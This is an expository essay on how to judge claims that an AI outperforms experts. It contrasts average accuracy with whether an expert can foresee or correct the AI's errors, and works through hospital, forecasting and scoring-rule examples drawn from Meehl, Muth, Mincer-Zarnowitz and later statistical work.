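# Superior accuracy and unpredictable error: two standards for saying that an AI outperforms experts

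## Two claims made when an AI is said to beat the experts

Statistical formulas and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make many estimates that trained people used to make, such as how ill a patient will become, what a company will earn, or whether it will rain. Researchers who compare the two kinds of estimate often report that the AI outperforms the experts. They may be making either of two claims, and even in ordinary cases one can be true while the other is false.

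Suppose a hospital uses a formula to estimate how many days a patient will stay after a hip operation, based on age, diagnosis and laboratory values. Over the last thousand patients, its estimates were more accurate than the physicians'. The formula estimates six days for an eighty-year-old woman. Her physician has just learned that the daughter who was going to look after her is ill and that the nursing home has no bed until next week. Neither fact is in the patient's file. Although the physician has a worse track record than the formula, she knows that six days is too few.

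The accuracy standard is the claim that the AI's average loss (its penalty for missing the truth) is lower than the experts' on a stated set of cases, by a stated measure. The unpredictability standard is the claim that nothing a given expert knows gives them reason to expect the AI's estimate to be too high or too low on average. The hospital's formula meets the accuracy standard but fails the unpredictability standard relative to this physician, on this patient.

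### The basic terms

An estimate is a number someone gives for a quantity before the true value is known. The residual is the true outcome minus the estimate, so a positive residual means the estimate was too low. Here are five invented patients, the last of whom is the woman of eighty. All figures are in days.

| Patient | True stay | Formula's estimate | Formula's residual | Physician's estimate | Physician's residual |
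|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | +3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 7 | −3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 3 | +3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | +4 | 10 | 0 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared residuals. For the formula it is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 16) / 5 = 3.8, and for the physician (9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 0) / 5 = 7.2. By this measure the formula is nearly twice as good. But if the physician had accepted the formula's answer for the first four patients and raised it from six days to nine for the fifth, the mean squared error would have been 0.8, far better than either achieved alone. Which of the two is better also depends on the measure. A hospital that cared only about never missing by more than three days would prefer the physician, whose largest residual is three.

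Many estimates are probabilities. These are calibrated if events happen as often as the estimates predict, so that 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen. Suppose a formula gives each of a hundred patients a 70 per cent chance of returning to hospital within a month, and seventy do return. The formula is perfectly calibrated on these patients. But suppose also that fifty of them live alone, and that forty-five of those return, compared with twenty-five of the other fifty. A nurse who knows who lives alone can then tell that the formula's estimate is too low for those patients and too high for the rest.

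A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The most common is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance and forecasts 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she forecasts 0.9 or 0.5 instead, she expects 0.25. A rule is called proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect her best score from forecasting 1.0, despite believing the chance is 70 per cent.

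A forecaster's information is everything she knows when she makes the estimate. The physician had information from a telephone call that the formula lacked. An expert has private information when she knows something relevant that the AI was not given. Most disputes in this subject depend on how much private information experts have.

### Clinical against statistical prediction

The accuracy standard comes from a dispute in psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining facts about a person into a forecast. Clinicians combine the facts in their heads, while a statistical rule uses an equation or a table to combine them the same way every time. Either method might be used to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole or whether a student will do well at college.

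Meehl had about twenty studies. The earliest was from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about Illinois prisoners, scored each as 0 or 1, and added them up. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 who scored below five did. A 1943 study by Sarbin is more instructive because the experts had much more information to work with. College counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. They were compared with an equation that used two variables, an aptitude score and the high-school record. The equation predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

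The pattern held as studies accumulated. Meehl restated the case in 1989 with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, and Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, summarised 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly a hit rate of 60 per cent against 50. By that count, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 came out about equal and 8 favoured the clinician. The eight had nothing obvious in common, and the clinicians' experience made little or no difference. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did they have less. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covered 48 predictions. By Recht's account, 52 per cent favoured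 the statistical method and 10 per cent the clinician.

Why should so crude a tool win so regularly? Recht's answer is that the contest is scored on averages, and that this very nearly settles the result. His argument is short. Sort people into groups whose recorded data are identical, and let q be the share of a group for whom the event happened. A rule that sees only the data must give everyone in the group the same forecast p. If S(p, y) is the penalty for forecasting p when the outcome is y, the group's average penalty is

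q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0),

and the overall average is these group averages weighted by size. Under the Brier score, or any other proper rule, the penalty is smallest when p = q. So the best forecast for anyone is the rate at which the event happens among people with the same data. A formula fitted to past cases aims at exactly that rate, and it will come close so long as the future resembles the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": whoever chooses the yardstick has more or less chosen the winner.

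The argument is sound, but it depends on Meehl's condition that the clinician and the formula have the same data. The physician with the telephone call has information that the formula lacks, so she can distinguish between two patients whom the formula must treat alike. The derivation does not rule out her doing so correctly.

### The broken leg

Meehl saw this himself, and his example has become the standard one. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema. In Grove and Meehl's retelling, it gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stay with 0.84. The equation may have an excellent record and keep it, but anyone who knows about the broken leg can tell that its estimate for this Friday is too high.

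Clinicians argued that if a broken leg justifies setting the formula aside, so does a parole officer's sense that a particular prisoner is different. Grove and Meehl reply with a hypothetical set of a hundred yes-or-no predictions, in which clinician and formula agree on eighty and so score the same on those. On the other twenty, exactly one of them is right each time, because there are only two possible answers. If the clinician were right on more than half of those twenty, she would beat the formula over the whole hundred. Studies show that clinicians generally do not beat it, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' exceptions tend to be wrong.

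They add that the cinema case is atypical, because anyone can see a hip cast and knows that the person wearing it is unlikely to go out that evening. When a parole board considers a special circumstance, it is usually unsure whether the circumstance is real and what follows from it.

This first conclusion goes too far when applied to real broken legs, as Grove and Meehl point out a page later. Most disagreements may arise because the clinician weighs the same facts worse than the formula does, or weighs them inconsistently from day to day, and have nothing to do with special facts. Suppose the clinician is right in eight of the twenty disagreements, so that she scores 68 to the formula's 72. Suppose also that four of the twenty were true broken legs and that she was right in all four, but in only four of the other sixteen. If she were forbidden to make the broken-leg exceptions and nothing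 else changed, her score would fall to 64. If she followed the formula everywhere except in those four cases, it would rise to 76. A reader of the published averages cannot tell this clinician from one whose every exception is a mistake. Grove and Meehl called this a very important question for research and wrote that they did not know of a single study that addressed it. They advised allowing exceptions but setting a high threshold for them.

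Some direct evidence on exceptions has appeared since, and most of what is available is discouraging for the experts. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, used the records of 40,539 people whom staff had assessed with a scored checklist of the risk of reoffending. Staff could make exceptions by overriding the score, that is, by replacing the checklist's risk level with their own. The adjusted levels generally predicted worse than the unadjusted ones. This result is about overrides taken together, so a minority of them may still have been good.

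In other settings, experts do have useful knowledge that the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, found that emergency physicians could tell riskier from safer patients among those with the same risk score. They argue that it is often more useful to ask whether the expert can improve the best algorithm a hospital could actually run than to ask which performs better on average.

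### Efficient markets and efficient agents

The unpredictability standard comes from finance. The efficient-market hypothesis holds that the price of a widely traded asset already reflects the available information about it. If public news of a merger makes a share worth more than its price, investors buy until the price has risen and they can no longer profit from the news. Prices can still be badly wrong, as crashes show, but according to the hypothesis, people can't reliably tell beforehand whether prices are too high or too low and profit from the error.

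In his classic 1970 review, Eugene Fama sorted tests of the efficient market hypothesis by whether the predictor knows only past prices, all public information, or private information as well. A market might pass the first kind of test and fail the last. Economists still argue about how far real markets pass any of them, and the strongest version of the hypothesis has fared poorly. Even if the hypothesis is true, some drift in prices is predictable, since investors demand a higher expected return for bearing risk. These disputes don't change the form of the claim, which is about what an outsider can foresee about an error and must specify what information the outsider has.

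Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, applied this idea about markets to machines under the name "epistemic efficiency". Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines it, within some domain, as "You cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates". In its example, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, and its estimate may be far off. But you should not expect it to guess 10 per cent too high. Whatever reasoning led you to expect that would also be available to the superintelligence, which would already have lowered its estimate to correct for it.

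A reader's comment on Arbital reduces the argument to two premises: an AI will not keep a bias it knows it has, and a superintelligence is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. That premise is plausible for the hypothetical agent with the star, since neither the agent nor the humans have private information about the atoms. It fails for the hospital's formula, and would fail for a much smarter successor with the same inputs, because neither could infer from age and laboratory values that a daughter has fallen ill.

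This is why efficiency is defined relative to an observer and a domain. The same agent can be efficient relative to one person and not to another. Arbital gives an example from chess for instrumental efficiency, a related concept that applies to choices of strategy, while epistemic efficiency applies to estimates. An ordinary player should assume that she will never find a better move than a modern chess program, but Arbital exempts a grandmaster with hours to study the position. Similarly, the hospital's accountant may be unable to predict the error in the formula's estimate of six days, while the physician who took the call may find it plainly too low.

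### What a benchmark measures

Markets tend to meet both standards together because trading improves accuracy and reduces foreseeable errors. A trader who can foresee an error in a price makes money by trading on it, which shrinks the error. A physician who notices that a formula is wrong may correct the one answer, but the formula will make the same mistake with the next patient whose daughter falls ill. The association between the two standards therefore may not carry over to AI, though it is natural to assume that it does.

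The usual way of testing an AI hides the difference between these standards. Testers give a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases with known answers, to the AI and to some experts, score each answer, and compare the averages. This tests the accuracy standard directly but not the unpredictability standard, because nobody asks the experts what they expect the AI's error to be. To make the contest fair, testers also often give the experts only the file the AI gets. That file omits the telephone call, which would have been the experts' best chance of knowing the error.

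Meehl came close to describing the missing measurement. His answer to the clinician who protests that "This one is different" was to count how often the clinician is right when he says so. Meehl expected the count to go against the clinician, and in the cases Orton and colleagues examined, it generally did. But this count is separate from the one behind the claim that an AI beats the experts, and an AI can top the benchmark whatever this count shows.

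## What it means for an error to be unpredictable

Counting how often clinicians are right to protest that a case is different requires first defining "right". The clinician has to know whether the formula's prediction will be too high or too low. An error by the formula isn't enough, because formulas nearly always miss by some amount.

Write Y for the true outcome, f for the AI's estimate, and G for everything a particular expert knows when she judges that estimate. The unpredictability standard is then

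E[Y − f | G] = 0,

or in words: the expected residual, given G, is zero. To see what this requires, sort the cases into groups that look the same to the expert and average the residuals within each group. Every group has to average zero.

Suppose ten of a hundred hip patients have nobody at home to look after them, and the formula's residuals average +3.6 days for those ten and −0.4 days for the other ninety. Over all hundred patients, the residuals average (10 × 3.6 − 90 × 0.4) / 100 = 0. The formula therefore meets the standard relative to the hospital's accountant, who cannot tell the two groups apart, but fails it relative to a physician who can.

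An equivalent condition is easier to test. The standard holds exactly when E[(Y − f) · g] = 0 for every quantity g that the expert could compute from what she knows. Here, let g be 1 for patients with nobody at home and 0 for the rest. The average product is 0.36, and one nonzero average is enough to show that the standard does not hold. Confirming the standard would require checking every such g, so in practice researchers can only report that the quantities they tried did not predict the error.

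The expectation in the formula describes the actual cases, so an expert can be mistaken about it. A clinician may feel sure that an estimate is too low even though the residuals average zero across all the patients who give her that feeling. Another may know about the missing nursing-home bed and fail to see that it matters. Strictly, the estimates fail the standard relative to this second clinician, although she would never have objected to them. A researcher who cares only about what experts can say should replace G with the expert's stated opinion, averaging the residuals over the cases where she said the estimate was too low. This is similar to Meehl's count, but it also includes the size of the errors.

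### Rational expectations

The condition comes from economics. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) proposed that firms' expectations are on the whole the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, given the same information. He called such expectations rational. He did not claim that entrepreneurs solve equations, agree with one another or predict perfectly.

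His simplest example is a crop that farmers cannot store and that takes a season to grow. Measure its price as a distance above or below the normal level. Farmers decide how much to grow from the price they expect, pᵉ, and the harvest then determines the actual price:

p = −(γ/β) · pᵉ − u/β.

Here γ measures how strongly supply responds to the expected price, β measures how strongly demand responds to the actual price, and u represents chance factors such as the weather. In an older account, the cobweb theorem, farmers expect the same price they got last season. Suppose γ/β is 0.8 and last season's price was 10 above normal. The farmers expect it to be 10 above normal again, so they plant heavily, and the price is on average 8 below normal. The expected residual is −18, and anyone who remembers last season's price can predict it.

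Muth's objection is that such a person could make money, for instance by running a farm or selling forecasts to the farmers. The profit disappears only when the expected price equals the average price that results from it. With these numbers, pᵉ = −0.8 · pᵉ, so pᵉ must be zero, the normal price. The residual then reflects only the weather, which nobody could know at planting time. Muth admitted that the real test was whether theories of this kind explain the facts better than their rivals. Econlib, an online economics library, describes the efficient-market theory of share prices as one of the first applications. In that theory, if investors' expectations are rational, price changes, properly adjusted, follow a random walk, meaning that today's price is the best available prediction of tomorrow's.

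### A regression of outcomes on forecasts

A few years later, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, showed how to check a forecaster's record for errors of this sort. They plotted outcomes against forecasts and fitted a straight line:

outcome = a + b × forecast + remainder.

If a = 0 and b = 1, no straight-line adjustment would have improved the forecasts. A forecaster who is always too low by the same amount has a positive a. A forecaster whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low has a slope b below 1.

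They applied this to forecasts by business economists, banks and financial magazines, and in most cases their tests rejected the combination a = 0 and b = 1. One group's forecasts of American national product for 1953 to 1963 averaged 447.3 billion dollars, against an actual average of 458.1 billion. The same group's forecasts of business spending on plant and equipment were nearly right on average, 32.0 billion against 32.6 billion, but the high forecasts tended to be too high and the low ones too low. The fitted line had a = 13.3 and b = 0.605, so a forecast of 40 billion corresponded to actual spending of about 37.5 billion, and a forecast of 25 billion to about 28.4 billion.

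Mincer and Zarnowitz also divided the mean squared error into three parts: the square of the average residual, (1 − b)² times the variance of the forecasts, and a remainder that no straight-line correction can remove. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) For plant and equipment, the shares were 4, 44 and 52 per cent. Someone who knew the line could have removed the first two parts, which made up almost half the error. But they fitted the line to the same ten years on which they measured the gain, and it would help in the eleventh year only if the economy and the forecasters behaved as before.

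The regression is a weak test of the unpredictability standard because G contains only the forecast itself. A forecast can pass even if someone who knows more could predict its errors, as the nurse could with the perfectly calibrated readmission formula. Mincer and Zarnowitz note that rationality in Muth's sense also requires the forecaster to use all available information. The test can be extended by adding the expert's facts to the right-hand side of the regression. If they help predict the outcome when the forecast is also included, the expert knew something about the error.

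### Usually too high, yet correct

Under a standard that rests on an average, an AI's errors can count as unpredictable even when someone could predict the direction of nearly all of them. Suppose an AI gives each of a hundred bridges a 1 per cent chance of failing inspection, and one of them fails. The residual is −0.01 for ninety-nine bridges and +0.99 for the other, so the residuals sum to zero. An engineer could have said of any bridge, with 99 per cent confidence, that the AI's figure would prove too high. But she could not have used this to improve the figures. Lowering them all to zero would have raised the average Brier score from 0.0099 to 0.0100, which is slightly worse. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, she would have received an infinite penalty for the one failure.

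Arbital gives a financial example. If someone makes money month after month by selling options in some straightforward way, a believer in efficient markets suspects that the seller will sometimes lose enough to wipe out all the gains.

The same thing happens with quantities whenever a few very large values pull up the average. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulates an asset whose value is the square of a normally distributed number. When its expected value is 1, its median is 0.455, and it is below 1 about 68 per cent of the time. A forecaster who correctly gives the mean will therefore be too high on about two days out of three. "Directional bias" in Yudkowsky's definition has to refer to the average error, since we can sometimes predict whether a forecast will probably be too high or too low even when it needs no correction.

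Rare events also make the standard hard to check. If the AI correctly forecasts a 1 per cent chance each time, a hundred forecasts will pass without an event 37 per cent of the time. An expert who concludes from such a run that the AI exaggerates the risk has very little evidence.

### Large errors of unknown direction

Suppose a patient is waiting for a biopsy result. Half of such patients go home after two days and half stay for ten. The formula predicts a stay of six days. The physician knows that this is wrong by exactly four days, but not in which direction, so the expected residual is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 = 0. If she changes the estimate to two or to ten, she doubles the expected squared error from 16 to 32.

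Volatile markets behave like this every day. The number that Gneiting squares in his simulation always has an expected value of zero, but its variance is

0.20 × (yesterday's value)² + 0.75 × (yesterday's variance) + 0.05.

If yesterday's variance was 1, today's variance is 4 when yesterday's value was 4, and 0.8 when it was 0. A trader who saw yesterday's jump to 4 knows that a typical miss today will be about 2 instead of 0.9, so she can hold more cash in reserve. The best forecast of today's value is zero in both cases.

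The physician may still be able to predict an error in another of the AI's estimates. If the formula's answer is "six days, give or take one", it contains estimates of both the stay and the squared residual. The estimated squared residual is 1 and the physician expects 16, so she can foresee an error in the margin but not in the number of days.

### Judging by hindsight

Suppose the outcome is the sum of a part that can be known and a part that cannot: Y = A + e, where A and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. The AI forecasts f = A, and nobody could do better without knowing e. Yet in the cases where Y turns out to be 5, the AI's forecasts average only 4.

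The reason is that an outcome as high as 5 usually includes some luck. The variance of Y is 4 + 1 = 5, and A contributes 4 of that, so on average A accounts for four fifths of any given outcome. The best possible forecast therefore looks too low among cases chosen for their high outcomes and too high among cases chosen for their low ones. The effect disappears if the cases are chosen by forecast instead, since outcomes average 5 when the AI forecasts 5.

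Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* how much damage this can do. In their simulation, only a third of the outcome's variance is predictable, so when the outcome is 3, the best forecast averages 1. They compared the best forecast with a forecast of zero every time and with a deliberately bad one, the "extremist", which always adds 2.5 to the best forecast. They scored all three on 10,000 cases, then on roughly the highest 5 per cent of outcomes.

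| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

On the full set the extremist is ten times worse than the best forecast. On the extreme cases it wins.

People often judge forecasters in this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, journalists sought out economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that nobody examines their false alarms, while they benefit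 greatly from one alarm that comes true. If inspectors looked only at the bridges that failed, an AI would get the best record by giving every bridge a 100 per cent chance of failing.

Economists had already encountered a mild form of the problem. When researchers regressed the changes firms expected in surveys on the actual changes, the slope came out below 1, which seemed to show that firms underestimate changes. Muth showed that rational forecasts would produce the same result, with a slope equal to the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the outcomes, or 4/5 in the example above. Mincer and Zarnowitz avoided this by regressing outcomes on forecasts, since the forecast is available first.

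This is why G can contain only what the expert knew before the outcome. If G included Y, the expected residual would equal the actual residual, and only an infallible AI would meet the standard. The physician's objection to six days was legitimate because the telephone call came before the long stay. A list of patients who stayed long, with a low estimate beside each, would not have shown that the error was predictable. Likewise, anyone who claims that an AI weather model underpredicts record heat needs to show it on days selected using the forecast or something else known in advance.

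The effect is weaker where outcomes are highly predictable, and Lerch and colleagues found that the best forecast then scores best even on the extreme cases. For harder problems, they recommend scores that concentrate on the probabilities a forecaster gives to extreme values but apply to every case, including those without an extreme outcome. On one such score, where lower is better, the best forecast gets 0.018 and the extremist gets 0.575. This works for forecasts that give probabilities for a range of outcomes, but they see no obvious remedy for forecasts that give a single number.

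### Answers chosen from a list

Many AI systems choose an answer instead of estimating a number, and a choice among diagnoses cannot be too high or too low. Suppose an AI picks one of ten possible skin diseases and a dermatologist is 70 per cent sure that it is wrong. If she has no idea which of the other nine is right, each has just under an 8 per cent chance by her estimate, so switching to any of them would cut her chance of being right from 30 per cent to less than 8 per cent.

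To improve on the AI, she needs a particular alternative that she thinks is likelier than its answer. No more than two of the nine alternatives could have a chance above 30 per cent, so her doubt helps her choose a better answer only if it is concentrated mostly on one or two of them. This problem does not arise when there are only two possible answers, because anyone who thinks one is probably wrong must think the other is probably right. Grove and Meehl's argument about the twenty disagreements relied on there being only two answers, so their conclusion about clinicians' exceptions does not carry over directly to a choice among ten diagnoses, where the clinician and the formula can both be wrong.

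The formal condition still applies if the AI states a probability for each answer. Let Yₖ be 1 if disease k is the true one and 0 otherwise, and let fₖ be the AI's probability for it. The standard then requires E[Yₖ − fₖ | G] = 0 for every k. If the AI was 95 per cent sure of its diagnosis and the dermatologist's 30 per cent is sound, the expected residual on that answer is −0.65. The AI is predictably overconfident, even though its diagnosis may be the best one available. The dermatologist cannot name a better one, but she has good reason to order a biopsy before treating the patient.

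### Estimates that lean on purpose

Sometimes the best answer is one that everybody expects to be too high. Suppose a hospital asks an AI how many beds to prepare for tonight, and each missing bed is nine times as bad as each empty one. The AI's probability distribution for the number needed is normal, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

Preparing one more bed saves the hospital nine units if the bed is needed and loses it one unit if not. Extra beds are therefore worth preparing until the chance of needing another falls to 10 per cent, where the expected saving equals the expected loss (9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9). That is the 90th percentile of the AI's belief, about 63 beds. The expected loss there is about 18 units, compared with about 40 if the hospital prepares 50 beds. On average, 13 beds will stand empty. Anyone can foresee this surplus, but correcting it would be a mistake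 because preparing fewer beds would raise the expected loss.

The result depends on costs rising in proportion to the miss. If they rose with the square of the miss, still weighted nine to one, the best answer would be about 59 beds. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) gives the general rule that anyone who requests a single number should specify which feature of the forecaster's belief it should report, and score it with a measure that suits that feature. Squared error suits the mean, absolute error suits the median, and lopsided linear costs like the hospital's suit a percentile.

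If judges ignore the rule, they can prefer a useless forecaster to an excellent one. In the simulation of an asset whose value is a squared number, Gneiting compares a statistician, who knows the process and gives the true mean each day, with a pessimist, who says 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, even though the average direction of the pessimist's errors is easy to predict and nobody can predict that of the statistician's. If the judges had announced in advance that they would use absolute error, the statistician could have reported medians and scored 0.86.

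The unpredictability standard still applies to estimates that are deliberately high or low if the residual is replaced with a quantity that suits the question. If the AI is estimating the 90th percentile of beds needed, the hospital should count how often the number needed stays within the estimate. That should happen nine times in ten among any group of nights that look alike to the expert. Suppose the head nurse knows when there is a football final, and the hospital runs short on four in ten of those nights. The AI's estimate is then too low for football nights, even if it is above the mean on every one of them.

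If an AI's estimates are consistently high, an outsider who does not know the costs of estimating too high or too low cannot tell whether the AI is biased or cautious, because some ratio of those costs will justify almost any consistent error in one direction. Economists have the same problem with markets, where a predictable return may be a pricing error or a reward for risk. Whoever sets up the test should therefore fix the costs before looking at the errors. No fixed ratio can justify a rate of shortages that changes with something the expert knows, as it does on football nights.

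### Before and after the answer

Whether an error is predictable can depend on whether the expert judges the AI before or after seeing its answer. An error is foreseeable if she can state its expected direction beforehand, and correctable if she can state it afterward and so improve the answer by adjusting it.

Suppose a physician knows that a patient will stay ten days, because no nursing-home bed is free until then. Half the time a clerk enters the delay in the file and the formula predicts ten days; otherwise it predicts six. Before she sees the prediction, the physician expects a residual of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = +2 days. She could ask the hospital to add two days to the formula's prediction for all such patients, which would lower the mean squared error from 8 to 4. If she sees each prediction first, she can leave the ten-day predictions alone and add four days to the six-day ones, which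 reduces the error to zero.

Now suppose that the clerk always records the delay, but a software fault makes the formula output eight or twelve at random. Before seeing the answer, the physician expects a residual of zero, so she cannot predict the error. Yet she can correct every answer once she sees it. An AI can therefore satisfy E[Y − f | G] = 0 relative to an expert who knows the truth exactly and would beat it every time.

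The forecasts of plant and equipment spending were close to this. Someone who knew the record could expect a forecast to be about 0.6 billion dollars too low before she saw it, but about 2.5 billion too high once she saw that it was 40 billion.

It therefore matters whether G includes the AI's answer. The condition rules out foreseeable error when G excludes the answer, but becomes the stricter E[Y − f | G, f] = 0 when the answer is included, which rules out correctable error. An AI that meets the stricter condition also meets the weaker one, because the error the expert expects before seeing the answer is an average of the errors she would expect after seeing each possible answer. The software fault shows that an AI can meet the weaker condition without meeting the stricter one.

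In these examples the physician knew the truth. An expert who is less certain must also treat the AI's answer as evidence about the patient. If she would predict a stay of ten days on her own and a formula with an excellent record predicts six, the formula may reflect something in the laboratory values that she missed. After considering both predictions, she might expect a stay of seven days. The correctable error is then one day, although the two predictions differed by four.

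## How accuracy and unpredictable error are related

The physician would have predicted ten days, but after seeing the formula's prediction of six, she expected seven. If seven is the right figure for such patients, the formula was off by one day and her original prediction was off by three. These two errors determine which of them is more accurate and whether the formula's answer is correctable.

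Here f is the AI's estimate, h is the expert's own estimate, and m = E[Y | f, h] is the average outcome among cases with the same pair of estimates. For this patient, f = 6, h = 10 and m = 7.

### Why an uncorrectable AI is at least as accurate

Let g be any rule for turning the two estimates into one number. Its residual is (Y − m) + (m − g), so its mean squared error is

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − m)² + 2E[(Y − m)(m − g)] + E(m − g)².

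The term with the 2 is zero. Among cases with the same f and h, m − g is a fixed number, and Y − m averages zero because m is the average of Y in that group. This leaves

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − m)² + E(m − g)².

So no rule can beat m, and any other rule adds the average squared distance between its answer and m. "Use the AI's answer" is one such rule and "use the expert's answer" is another:

E(Y − f)² = E(Y − m)² + E(m − f)²

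E(Y − h)² = E(Y − m)² + E(m − h)².

Suppose the expert cannot correct the AI's answers after seeing them. Then f = m, so the AI's last term is zero, and the expert's cannot be negative. The AI is therefore at least as accurate as she is, and more accurate unless the two always agree. This holds even if she knows more than her number conveys, because if she cannot correct the AI's answer using everything she knows, she cannot correct it using her number alone.

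The converse fails because superior accuracy requires only that E(m − f)² be smaller than E(m − h)², whereas an uncorrectable AI must have E(m − f)² = 0. For patients like the one above, the formula's expected squared error is 1 above the minimum and the physician's is 9 above it. The formula is much more accurate than the physician, but its answer is still a day too low.

The proof also gives a check for past cases. If f = m, the expert's mean squared error must exceed the AI's by exactly E(f − h)², the average squared disagreement between them. For the five hip patients in the opening table, the physician's mean squared error exceeds the formula's by 7.2 − 3.8 = 3.4, but the average squared disagreement is 7.4. In a large sample, a mismatch like that would show that someone could improve the formula's answers, but not whether doing so requires a physician.

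### Three parts of the AI's error

Some corrections need no expert. A clerk who has only the formula's past estimates and the actual stays can work out c = E[Y | f], the average outcome for each estimate, and report that instead. Since c lies between what the AI reports and what someone could report with both estimates, it divides the AI's error into three parts:

E(Y − f)² = E(f − c)² + E(c − m)² + E(Y − m)².

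The cross terms vanish for the same reason as before. E(f − c)² is miscalibration, which anyone with the AI's record can remove. Removing E(c − m)² also requires the expert's estimate. E(Y − m)² remains even with the best possible use of both estimates.

For an example, measure each stay in days above or below the average, and let Y = A + B + e. A is the effect of the patient's medical condition, B is the effect of circumstances at home, and e is everything else. They are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances 4, 1 and 1. The formula reads the medical file but overreacts to it, so f = 1.5A. The physician knows only about the home, so h = B. Then c = A and m = A + B, and each part of the formula's error equals 1:

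- miscalibration: E(0.5A)² = 0.25 × 4 = 1
- what only the physician can fix: E(B²) = 1
- what neither can fix: E(e²) = 1

The formula's mean squared error is 3 and the physician's is 4 + 1 = 5. If the formula gives +6 days, the clerk can lower this to +4. If the physician knows that the home will add a day, she can raise it to +5.

However, she has to combine the numbers correctly. Once the clerk has fixed the formula, its error is 2. Averaging its answer with her own raises the error to 0.25 × 5 + 1 = 2.25, while adding the two numbers lowers it to 1. Both estimates are calibrated, but their average is not, because the true deviation is on average twice what it predicts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) warn in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that combining calibrated forecasts usually does not give a calibrated one.

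They also prove that the three-part split holds for probability forecasts under any proper scoring rule. The proof above therefore applies to probabilities too, when the AI's and the expert's forecasts are scored by the same rule. For example, the readmission formula gave all hundred patients a 70 per cent chance, although the true rate was 90 per cent for those living alone and 50 per cent for the rest. None of its Brier score of 0.21 comes from miscalibration. The nurse could remove 0.04 of it, but not the remaining 0.17.

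In their example, a classifier gives every case a 50 per cent chance, when half the cases have a 90 per cent chance and half have a 10 per cent chance. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, yet 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25 comes from failing to tell the two halves apart. Under the logarithmic score, this part of the error is 0.53 bits out of 1, and it measures how much information about the outcome the AI's answer leaves out.

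Statisticians call this part the grouping loss, because the AI has grouped together cases that differ. *Beyond calibration* (2022) takes the split from Kull and Flach, and *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits Murphy and Winkler with noticing in 1977 that zero miscalibration within groups does not rule out a grouping loss. A calibration chart cannot reveal the grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that recalibration cannot reduce it either, because recalibration replaces each answer with a better one based only on the original answer. Reducing it requires building a model that retains more information or getting more information from the nurse.

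Some of the error that neither the AI nor the expert can remove may be predictable rather than due to chance. For example, a ward manager who knows that half the therapists are on leave next week can predict some of e. Extending the split to include her would make that part a separate term, for error that she alone could remove.

### Four pairs of forecasters

The cases in the table have the same Y but differ in what the formula and the physician know. N represents random copying errors in the file, independent of everything else, with variance 3. The last three columns give mean squared errors.

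| Formula uses | Physician uses | f | h | Formula | Physician | Best use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical file | Home circumstances | A | B | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| File and home | Medical file | A + B | A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Garbled copy of the file | Medical file | A + N | A | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Home circumstances | Medical file | B | A | 5 | 2 | 1 |

When the formula uses the file and the physician knows about the home, the formula is far more accurate, but she can foresee and correct its errors. If she knows that the home will add two days, she can say before seeing the estimate that it will be two days too low on average.

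When the formula has both sources, it has already used everything she knows. Only e is left, and she has nothing to correct.

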